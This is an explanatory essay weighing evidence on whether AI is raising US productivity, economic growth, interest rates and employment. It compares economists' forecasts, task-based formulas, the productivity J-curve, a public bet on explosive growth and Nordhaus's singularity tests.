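The economist Chad Syverson argues in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group that AI probably did not start the recent rise in US productivity growth. Labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, when investment in AI was still small. The timing better fits the easing of the pandemic, when Americans were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusually high rates. AI could have begun to contribute later, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer growth stays at the higher rate.

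If AI has contributed to productivity growth, that growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2019 to 2025 with its contribution in 2007 to 2019. Industries that used more AI did improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. The correlation more than doubles without retail, which sped up a great deal despite using little AI, though Syverson warns that leaving out an industry that doesn't fit the pattern is risky. Li made a similar comparison for 2024 and 2025. Of the four industries that use AI most (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services contributed more to growth than before the pandemic.

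The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in one of those industries, the information sector, rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker had already been growing by 7.68% a year since 2010, so the latest rise is only about 6 percentage points above its earlier growth rate.

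The information sector employs 1.8% of workers, but the St. Louis Fed's figures imply that each of them produces about four times as much as the average worker. The sector therefore accounts for roughly 7% of output, and 6 extra percentage points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to national growth. That would be a real contribution if AI caused it by helping people work. But part of the jump may come from data-centre companies, which produce a lot with few staff by selling computing power to AI developers. Their growth has little to do with how productively anyone uses AI.

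Productivity growth differs just as much between other parts of the economy. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity fell by 0.1% in manufacturing and rose by 5.0% among nonfinancial corporations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Someone who picked a series after seeing the results could find evidence of either stagnation or rapid growth.

### From single tasks to whole firms

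Trials mostly find large gains on single tasks, while evidence of gains across whole firms is weaker. In Merali's randomised trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 AI models or with none. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute because they worked faster, and 146% more counting bonuses for quality. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. The gain was $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps in other software, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Participants had only a simple chatbot, so this contrast may not hold for the agents of late 2026. Frey cites a large field study of customer support, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average and helped novices most, and contrasts it with METR's trial,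 in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. Fortune (2026) reports that executives claimed larger gains for their firms than researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but companies have an obvious incentive to report success.

Gains shrink between the task and the firm for several reasons. Suppose an employee spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI can help with, and AI cuts that time by 40%, saving 4 hours. If checking the AI's work takes 1.5 hours, 2.5 hours remain. If the employee spends half of that on useful work, the gain is 1.25 hours, or about 3% of the week. If four in ten employees use AI this way, the firm's gain is 1.25%. Even this gain may not raise sales, because the manager who approves the work or the customer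 who buys it may be no faster than before.

Frey calls the time spent checking AI output a "verification tax" and expects it to keep AI's benefits below those of the computer boom. Spreadsheets do arithmetic reliably, but an AI system can produce a plausible legal citation that doesn't exist, so a lawyer has to check each one. Checking takes the least time where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, as in routine customer support.

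Merali found that newer models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not produce better work than people using older models. The users seem to have stopped once the result was good enough. Transformative-AI forecasters assume that firms will eventually let AI work without people, which would remove this limit and much of the checking. If they do, today's trials of people using chatbots will be a poor guide to productivity gains.

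### A formula for AI's effect

Economists often use a simple formula to estimate how much these savings could add up to across the economy:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

If AI makes something 10% cheaper, and that thing accounts for 5% of all costs, the economy can produce the same output for 0.5% less. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used this formula to forecast a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it to forecast 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. Merali's version gives about 20%. It has no separate input for the share of tasks worth automating, which is equivalent to setting that share at 100%.

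| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Merali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 60% | 19.9% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 100% (implied) |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 175.1% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 19.9% |

Acemoglu's calculation is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066. Aghion and Bunel's result is about ten times as large. The biggest reason is that they think AI affects three times as many tasks, and they also think more than twice as many of those tasks are worth automating. Labour's share of costs explains very little of the difference.

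Merali's productivity estimate is 30 times Acemoglu's for two reasons. Both assume that AI affects about a fifth of tasks, but Merali expects models to keep improving, so the saving on each task is 6.5 times as large. Merali also assumes that running the models will stay cheap, so the implied share of those tasks worth automating is more than four times as large.

The 175.1% figure makes sense as a gain in output per hour but not as a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 2.751 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for the same output. With 64% as the cost saving, the formula gives 7.2%, close to Aghion and Bunel's result, instead of 20%. The formula is an approximation that works well for small changes, so for large ones the answer depends heavily on how the economist expresses the gain. A compromise that uses logarithms gives about 11.5%.

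Anton Korinek and colleagues applied a similar formula to the years up to 2030. The MIT Stone Center calculates that even their extreme scenario, in which AI affects half of all tasks and people use it in 60% of cases, would add only 2.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Their modest scenario would add 0.12 percentage points.

The formula also caps the possible gain at 57%, which is the result if AI did every task in the economy at no cost (100% × 100% × 100% × 57%). Over ten years that is about 4.6% a year, with no further gain afterwards. This case is too extreme to be a forecast, but it shows that the formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever numbers an economist puts in.

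All four inputs describe tasks people already do and what those tasks cost now. A drug or material that nobody has invented yet has no share of today's costs, so the formula gives it no weight. The formula also leaves out any change in the speed of invention. If AI-driven research raised TFP growth from 1% to 2% a year, the economy would be about 10% more productive after ten years than it would otherwise have been, even if AI saved no time on existing tasks.

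A low result from the formula is not evidence against the transformative-AI forecast, because that forecast depends on faster invention. The formula is more useful for estimating what the normal-technology forecast implies over ten years, though even then economists' estimates can reasonably differ by a factor of ten.

### The J-curve

Weak productivity figures might also mean that firms are still investing in changes that will benefit them later. Syverson developed this idea, the productivity J-curve, with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. To make good use of a new technology, firms must train staff and redesign procedures. Statisticians count the hours employees spend redesigning how a firm works but record no output for them, whereas they would count a new office as output.

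Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. One year, ten of them redesign the firm's procedures while the other 90 make 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although everyone worked as much as usual. The next year, all 100 use the new procedures and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, but the firm is only 20% more productive than at the start. Part of that 20% is a return on the redesign, which the statistics did not include as capital.

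Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Rock found that, for earlier technologies, measured productivity could be too low for well over a decade, with a total error of 10% or more. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan built the same mechanism into a model of the US economy, in which a technology that could eventually raise productivity by 1% first lowers measured total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.4%, as firms move workers from production to reorganisation. They note that heavy investment in AI alongside ordinary TFP growth is consistent with the early part of a J-curve. The same pattern would fit equally well if AI had little effect.

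But the J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth. Investment that statisticians don't count lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan put spending on organisation and training at about 5% of GDP. For this spending to hide an extra 3 points of growth a year for three years, firms would have to raise it to about 14% of GDP. That would be obvious, because millions of people would be retraining or redesigning procedures instead of serving customers. To hide half a point a year over the same period, the spending would need to rise only to 6.5%, which could easily pass unnoticed.

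The J-curve makes the normal-technology forecast hard to refute with productivity data. Its supporters can explain slow growth by saying that firms are still reorganising, and a rise to 3% by saying that reorganisation has worked, as it did with computers. Giving a date would make the forecast easier to test, but Narayanan and Kapoor speak only of decades. Messer (2026), who runs an AI company, predicts in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that AI will take five to eight years to show up in the productivity data, compared with fifteen for computers. If the count starts at ChatGPT's release, the prediction will have failed unless productivity growth has risen by the end of 2030.

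The size of the productivity gain is a better test than its timing. In the Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson writes that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. No economy has had the rise of 5 to 10 percentage points that some AI enthusiasts expect. Growth that stayed well above 3.5% would therefore count against the normal-technology forecast, no matter where firms were on the J-curve.

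People who expect transformative AI can also use the J-curve to explain away slow growth, but it fits their forecast less well, because if AI can redesign a firm's procedures and train its staff, the reorganisation should be short.

### How many years of data a test needs

Productivity growth varies widely from year to year even when its long-run trend is steady. Growth calculated from the annual index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series was 4.4% in 1992, 0.2% in 1993, 5.5% in 2020 and −1.6% in 2022. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the yearly figures typically lie from their average, was about 1.3 percentage points for 1988 to 1999. Adding 2020 to 2025 raises it to 1.6. For a rough calculation, 1.5 is reasonable.

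Suppose an economist wants to know whether the trend has risen above 2%. The economist accepts a 5% risk of announcing a rise that has not happened, and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that has. If the rise is d percentage points, the number of years needed is

n = (2.49 × 1.5 / d)²

The 2.49 comes from the two risks the economist has chosen. Because d is squared, a rise half as large takes four times as long to detect.

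| New trend | Rise above 2% | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| With Acemoglu's gain | 0.07 points | About 2,800 |
| With Aghion and Bunel's gain | 0.68 points | About 30 |
| 3% | 1 point | 14 |
| 3.2% (economists' median if AI progress is rapid) | 1.2 points | 10 |
| 4% | 2 points | 4 |
| 5% | 3 points | 2 |

The time needed to tell 3% from 2% falls to 11 years if the standard deviation is 1.3 points and rises to 16 if it is 1.6. Telling 5% from 2% takes two years in every case.

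Two years would still be too few after a recession. Syverson regards the pandemic jump in productivity as mostly a measurement problem. When restaurants and hotels closed, many jobs with low output per hour disappeared, which raised the average. The formula also assumes that each year is independent of the last, but a jump caused by unusual conditions often reverses, as it did in 2022. Three or four years of data without a recession would be much more reliable.

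### What the figures for 2027 to 2029 could show

The Bureau should publish the first complete figures for 2027 to 2029 in early 2030, since it usually releases its fourth-quarter estimate in February or March. A three-year average has a standard deviation of about 0.87 points. The table shows the probability that the average would exceed each of two thresholds under three trends.

| Average growth, 2027 to 2029 | If the trend is 2% | If the trend is 3% | If the trend is 5% |
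|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3% | 12% | 50% | 99% |
| Above 4% | 1% | 12% | 88% |

Average productivity growth of exactly 3% would be only about twice as probable under a 3% trend as under a 2% trend, so it would be weak evidence of the faster trend. Average growth of 5% would be about 400 times as probable under a 5% trend as under a 2% trend. A threshold of 4% is therefore better than one of 3% for distinguishing an unprecedented boom from the kind that computers produced.

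Growth above 4% could have causes other than AI, such as firms buying far more equipment or running what they had for longer hours. If better technology were responsible, utilisation-adjusted TFP should also rise strongly, and growth should be fastest in industries where people use AI for much of their work. Growth limited to data centres and their suppliers would indicate heavy investment in AI but would be little evidence of its benefits.

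An average near 2% would practically rule out a 5% trend over those three years, but it would not rule out transformative AI soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, and even very capable AI would need some time to affect a whole economy, so the figures for 2027 could look ordinary under its forecast. Ordinary figures for 2029 would be harder to explain, unless companies had deliberately slowed down or were keeping their best systems for their own research. Looking at each year separately also helps, because growth of 2%, 2% and 8% has the same average as three years of 4% but shows a jump in the final year. A year at 8% would be four standard deviations above a 2% trend.

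If growth is slow, people who see AI as a normal technology could also still disagree about how much it adds to productivity. Three years of data cannot distinguish Acemoglu's forecast, which implies that AI adds almost nothing, from Aghion and Bunel's, which implies that AI raises annual productivity growth by about as much as it has risen in the US since the 2010s.

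## Economic growth, jobs and interest rates

GDP grows when people produce more per hour or work more hours, so an AI boom large enough to transform productivity should raise GDP unless it also puts a great many people out of work. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

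GDP statistics can confirm a boom only after it has started. Interest rates might reveal one earlier, because they depend partly on what investors expect. Employment figures can help show whether AI is replacing workers or assisting them.

### Growth forecasts and what they imply

The highest forecasts come mostly from people who work in AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "probably not" and call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, even though they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue.

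*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models three scenarios for how AI takes over cognitive work up to 2030. The scenarios are not intended as predictions, and the paper assigns them no probabilities.

| Forecast or scenario | Annual GDP growth | Size of the economy after 15 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
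| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% by 2030 | 1.4 times |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4% to 5% | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% by 2030 | 2.2 times |
| Amodei | 10% to 15% | 4.2 to 8.1 times |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% by 2030 | 10 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 51 times |

Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, so their 15.4% is 16.6% in ordinary terms.

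Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how rich people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years. Growth of 16.6% a year multiplies it by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% a year over the next ten to double income by year 15, or 25% a year to multiply it by ten.

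This exercise shows how large a change a forecast of double-digit growth implies, but it isn't evidence against the forecast. People judge what income is plausible in 2041 from a lifetime of growth at about 2%, and Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect AI to break that pattern.

Some forecasts can be checked soon. Elon Musk guessed in September 2026 that AI would roughly double US growth to about 4% in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited internal models in which US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030. That is 47% above the present $30 trillion, though The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) describes it as nearly double. The figure is close to the one in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, so it may be one of three possibilities rather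 than Anthropic's central expectation.

Growth of 4% in 2027 would be weak evidence for the transformative-AI forecast, because the US economy grew by 4.7% in 1999, during the dot-com boom. Building data centres also counts as output, whether or not anyone later makes good use of them. The head of the International Monetary Fund said in October that investment in AI infrastructure was keeping world growth at around 3% (Shalal and Wee, 2026, *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits*).

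Forecasts may vary because people are imagining different technologies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI researchers usually assume artificial general intelligence, while the lowest economic estimates cover only recent models such as GPT-4. That explains some of the low forecasts, but not those of Moll and Imas or of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who predicted growth of only 3.3% even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. These economists expect bottlenecks in the rest of the economy.

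### Bottlenecks in a whole economy

Moll and Imas stress that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. In the textbook model, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are only so many people to work with the machines. If machines can also do the people's work, this limit disappears.

Suppose machines did all the work, and each dollar's worth of machines produced $0.80 of output a year. An economy that invested a quarter of its output and lost 5% of its machines to wear each year would grow by 15% a year (0.25 × 0.80 − 0.05). Korinek and colleagues assume that the US economy has $3.50 of capital for every dollar of annual output. At that ratio, each dollar of capital produces only about $0.29 a year, and the same calculation gives growth of 2%. If the machines were computers that lost 20% of their value a year, growth would be zero even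 if each dollar's worth produced $0.80. Fast growth therefore requires machines that can replace people, last a long time and are cheap relative to what they produce.

Growth will also be slower if machines can do only some of the work. How much slower depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 0.5, if one thing becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, buyers use only about 5% more of it relative to the other, so they spend a smaller share of their money on the thing that became cheaper.

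Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. Suppose a fraction f of spending goes to tasks that AI can do, the economy does m times as much of those tasks as before, and the inputs to every other task stay fixed. Then

output = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/m)

where output was 1 before. This has the same form as Amdahl's law for the speed of research. With f at 30%, doing twice as much of the automated tasks raises output 1.18 times, and doing ten times as much raises it 1.37 times. If the tasks become free and the economy does them without limit, f/m falls to zero and output rises 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times, and no more. A gain of that size spread over ten years would add about 3.6% a year to growth, and then nothing.

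For example, if legal research and drafting became free, a law firm could prepare any number of documents, but it would still need clients to make decisions and judges to hear cases.

The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity, as the next table shows for the same 30% of tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible rise in output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.13 times |
| 0.5 | 1.43 times |
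| 0.75 | 2.9 times |
| 0.9 | 25 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Economists are unsure of the true figure. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates ranging from below one to above one, so the evidence is consistent with either a tight limit or no limit.

The estimate of a 1.43-fold rise in output also assumes that other inputs stay fixed. If the people and equipment that had done the automated 30% moved evenly into the remaining tasks, output would roughly double (1/0.7²). Retraining a paralegal as a nurse takes years, so the lower figure is a better guide to the short run and the higher one to the long run.

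The limit on output changes most if AI keeps taking over new tasks. With other inputs fixed, output can at most double when half of all tasks are free, and can reach at most 10 times its original level at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Steady automation would therefore make growth accelerate. If AI took over another 5% of all tasks each year, the limit would rise by 8% as the share went from 30% to 35%, and by 33% as it went from 80% to 85%. To keep growth near 11% a year this way, AI would have to take over a tenth of the remaining tasks every year, and those would increasingly be the hardest ones.

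Economists who have built full models of this idea disagree about the result. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* argues that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", even when automation is nearly complete. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that machine productivity has historically grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, but the tasks that people still do become weak links that limit it.

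*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that this model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, when in practice inventors would have a strong incentive to work on whichever task was holding back the rest. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes another model, in which fast enough automation of new tasks overcomes the drag from bottlenecks. The article adds that if the feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth, the explosion may take many decades. Both sides' models therefore allow for a long period of ordinary-looking growth.

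### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they say must all hold for AI to bring double-digit growth soon.

**Fast automation across the whole economy.** Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. In their extreme scenario, people use AI for 30% of all work by 2030. People who expect fast growth can answer that 30% is far from the whole economy and may be enough. In a model by Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks, which surprised the researchers who built the model. The required speed of adoption is also less extreme than it sounds. In the extreme scenario, people go from using AI for 10% of the work it can do to 60% in three and a half years. On an S-curve, that is a growth rate of about 0.74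 a year, compared with about 0.5 for the share of US firms using AI. But the rate for firms counts any use of AI, and intensive use is harder to achieve.

**Continued high spending on what AI produces.** When something becomes cheap, people often spend less on it in total and more on other things. Agriculture employed 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. *The task is not the job* describes Imas's view that spending will move towards goods and services that customers value partly because a person made them. It also argues that many jobs are too messy for AI to take over whole, even if AI can do the separate tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. Their case is strongest if robots can soon do physical work and weakest for services such as live theatre,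 where a performance by a machine would be a different product.

Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* asks whether demand could collapse as a result. A shift of income from workers to owners of capital can also reduce spending, because owners tend to save more of their income. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, however, workers' total income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because their share of income falls by a quarter but the economy is about a third larger. Governments could also tax some of the gains and redistribute them. But the scenario's model leaves out the feedback from weak demand to lost jobs, so it can't rule out a slump.

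The assumption that AI-driven cyber incidents destroy no economic value is the easiest to relax. An attack that permanently destroyed a tenth of output would lower average growth over 15 years by only 0.7 percentage points. To cut growth from 15% to 5%, attacks would have to do nearly that much new damage every year. The larger danger is that fear of attacks would keep firms and governments from connecting AI to important systems, which would slow automation.

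Korinek and colleagues' results suggest that a short burst of economic growth doesn't require explosive technological progress from AI automating research. In their extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15% even though AI has increased the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Almost all the growth comes from AI taking over existing tasks very quickly. If this automation stopped in 2030, growth would fall back, so research matters more for keeping growth high than for starting it. Their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and they regard its estimate of the effect of automating research as probably a lower bound.

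A list of five necessary assumptions can make a conclusion look less likely than it is. If the assumptions were independent, all five would hold only 8% of the time at a 60% chance each, or 33% of the time at 80% each. But they are not independent. AI good enough to automate research would probably also be good at finding ways around scarce materials and at defending computer networks. Moll and Imas's argument is more convincing as a list of ways growth could stall than as a calculation of how unlikely that growth is.

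### The growth bet

In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. Otherwise Moll's side wins in early 2034, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis first publishes the final quarter's figure.

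The bet meets all the conditions for a usable test and has a procedure for close results. It compares output with its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

At the bet's odds, both sides would break even if the chance of explosive growth were 20%. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher, and Moll's side thinks it is lower. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine. Winnings are worth less to someone who has just become much richer along with everyone else, so a person betting for personal profit might need to think the chance was well above 20% before taking MacAskill's side. MacAskill's own winnings, however, would go to charity.

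Moll's side could win even if the normal-technology forecast were wrong. If income per person grew by 10% a year from 2028 to 2033, a total of 77% over six years, MacAskill's side would still lose. Moll himself thinks 4% to 5% a year is a reasonable baseline, which would be an extraordinary rate for a rich country to sustain. Growth could also stay low because of bottlenecks, even if firms adopted AI quickly, or because governments deliberately slowed AI down.

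As an invented example, suppose explosive growth by 2033 has a 40% probability under the transformative-AI forecast and a 1% probability under the normal-technology forecast. If MacAskill's side won, a reader who had given the transformative-AI forecast a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 98%. If Moll's side won, the reader should lower it only to 38%.

An earlier bet, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, sets an even higher threshold. One of its conditions is that world output exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in some year before 2043.

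### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The bet depends on whether explosive growth arrives, while the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that it was approaching in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines a singularity as a point after which growth rises sharply because improvements in computing spread through the economy ever faster.

The theory again depends on substitution. In a 2017 draft by Nordhaus, growth takes off if information can easily replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. If it can't, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy as a whole. In one simulation, described in *Failed Singularity Model*, the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, and growth accelerates even though the productivity of capital improves by a steady 10% a year.

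Nordhaus compared the theory's predictions with US data. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes the results in the paper's first version in plain language.

| What Nordhaus examined | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on different consumer goods | Spending moves towards goods that become cheap fastest | No |
| Productivity growth | Accelerates | No |
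| Prices of investment goods relative to wages | Fall faster and faster | No |
| Capital relative to output | Rises quickly | No |
| Capital owners' share of income | Rises towards 100% | Yes, but it would take about a century |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rises towards 100% | Yes, but it would take more than a century |

For the spending test, Nordhaus used US consumption data going back to 1929, divided into 89 categories. Categories whose prices rose tended to take a larger share of spending, the pattern that creates bottlenecks. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Nordhaus concluded that growth of 20% a year was at least 100 years away.

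These tests are good at detecting a slow approach, but extrapolating from them is risky because their data predate generative AI. An elasticity estimated from spreadsheets and industrial robots may not apply to machines that can do most of what an office worker does. The tests can also give a false alarm, because a data-centre boom would raise information technology's share of capital even if the investment turned out to be a mistake.

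The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates a version of the tests every month. It uses several indicators, with set rules for rating the strength of evidence from each, so that a single unusual series doesn't decide the result. On 1 July 2026 the lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

Capital's share of income may be the most useful of these series in the next few years. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it rises from 40% to 55% by 2030. In the substantial scenario, it rises to 44%, nearly as large a change in four years as the United States saw in the four decades after 1980. In the modest scenario, it barely changes.

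### Interest rates

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. If many people save less and borrow more, lenders can charge higher interest. An expected boom should therefore raise real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) before the boom arrives. Economists often write this as

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%.

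Expecting AI to cause a catastrophe should also raise interest rates, since people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. If people thought they had a 3% chance of dying from AI each year, rates would be about 3 percentage points higher. Interest rates are an attractive test because they should rise under both the hopeful and the frightening versions of the transformative-AI forecast.

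Real interest rates rose sharply after 2021, but mostly too early for AI to be the cause. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds went from about −1% at the end of 2021 to about 1.5% in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. The yield peaked at about 2.5% in October 2023 and was a little under 2% at the end of 2025. Investors who confidently expected ten years of 10% growth would have demanded a far higher yield.

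Investors could still have thought a boom was possible. With the same formula, a 20% chance of ten years at 10% growth and an 80% chance of ten years at 2% would raise the ten-year real rate by only a little over one percentage point. A change of that size is easy to miss because central-bank policy, government borrowing, the savings of ageing populations and other factors also move interest rates. Low rates are good evidence that investors do not consider a boom likely within a few years, but they don't show whether investors put the chance at 2% or 15%.

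Low interest rates and heavy investment in data centres could both be reasonable responses to the same modest chance of a boom, even though they seem to point in different directions. Carollo and colleagues report that this investment has climbed sharply and will probably rise further. A modest chance of an enormous profit can justify heavy spending by companies, but it need not affect the price of a safe bond much.

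Bond prices may not reflect AI's prospects accurately. Investors who expect a boom in 2031 can bet on higher rates now, but they may lose money for years while they wait for others to agree. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates, but AI companies that borrow heavily to build data centres raise rates even if no boom follows. A real ten-year rate above 5% would strongly suggest that investors expected rapid growth, unless a government debt crisis or a fight against inflation could explain it.

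### Employment in 2025 and 2026

The clearest early sign of AI's effect on jobs comes from young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment from late 2022 to mid-2025. It compares the occupations most and least exposed to AI, based on how much of the work AI can do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall.

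The comparison was within firms, so a company that was shrinking for other reasons could not produce the result by itself. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than assist with it, as one would expect if AI were responsible. But the design can't exclude a change that affected junior programmers everywhere. Technology firms, for example, had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, just before the period studied. New graduates usually suffer most when firms stop hiring.

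Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on either and could rule out average changes larger than about 2%. This does not necessarily conflict with the American result, because an average over all workers can hide a fall among the youngest, and Danish firms may differ from American ones.

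Carollo and colleagues think AI's effects on the labour market across the whole economy have been small and somewhat mixed so far. They see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come.

Total hiring has nevertheless been very weak. After revisions, the United States added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, while output kept growing. Fortune reports that Brynjolfsson took this combination as a sign that productivity gains from AI were finally arriving.

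CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation. After the pandemic, many firms kept more staff than they needed because they feared they could not hire again, and they have since let the extra workers go. If AI were the cause, the industries most exposed to it should have cut labour most. The think tank tried six measures of exposure, one based on about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted which industries had cut labour since 2022. This is strong evidence against AI as the main cause of weak hiring, but weaker evidence against the payroll study, because a fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in a few occupations would barely affect an industry's total.

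### An employment pattern that would separate the forecasts

High unemployment alone would do little to distinguish the two forecasts, because ordinary recessions also cause it. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios suggest a more distinctive pattern, and the table shows their results for the start of 2030. Cognitive occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of US workers.

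| Measure | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment in cognitive occupations since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In a recession, output falls and builders lose their jobs along with office workers. In the extreme scenario, output grows at a record rate while office jobs disappear and builders' pay rises sharply, because their work has become the bottleneck. In *LAIbor Economics*, a lecture for students, Autor (2026) likewise says that a task that remains a bottleneck to automation creates demand for labour.

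Pay and employment have to be read together, because a large change in the labour market could show up mainly in pay. If employers could cut pay freely, the extreme scenario would leave only 2.6% of cognitive workers unemployed, but pay for cognitive work would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay hardly adjusted, 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

Transformative AI might also create jobs. The Carnegie Endowment describes an "excited" camp that expects higher productivity to increase demand for the work people do best, and an "alarmed" camp that expects AI to replace whole jobs. Full employment in 2029 would therefore be stronger evidence against the alarmed camp's view than against forecasts of fast growth in general.

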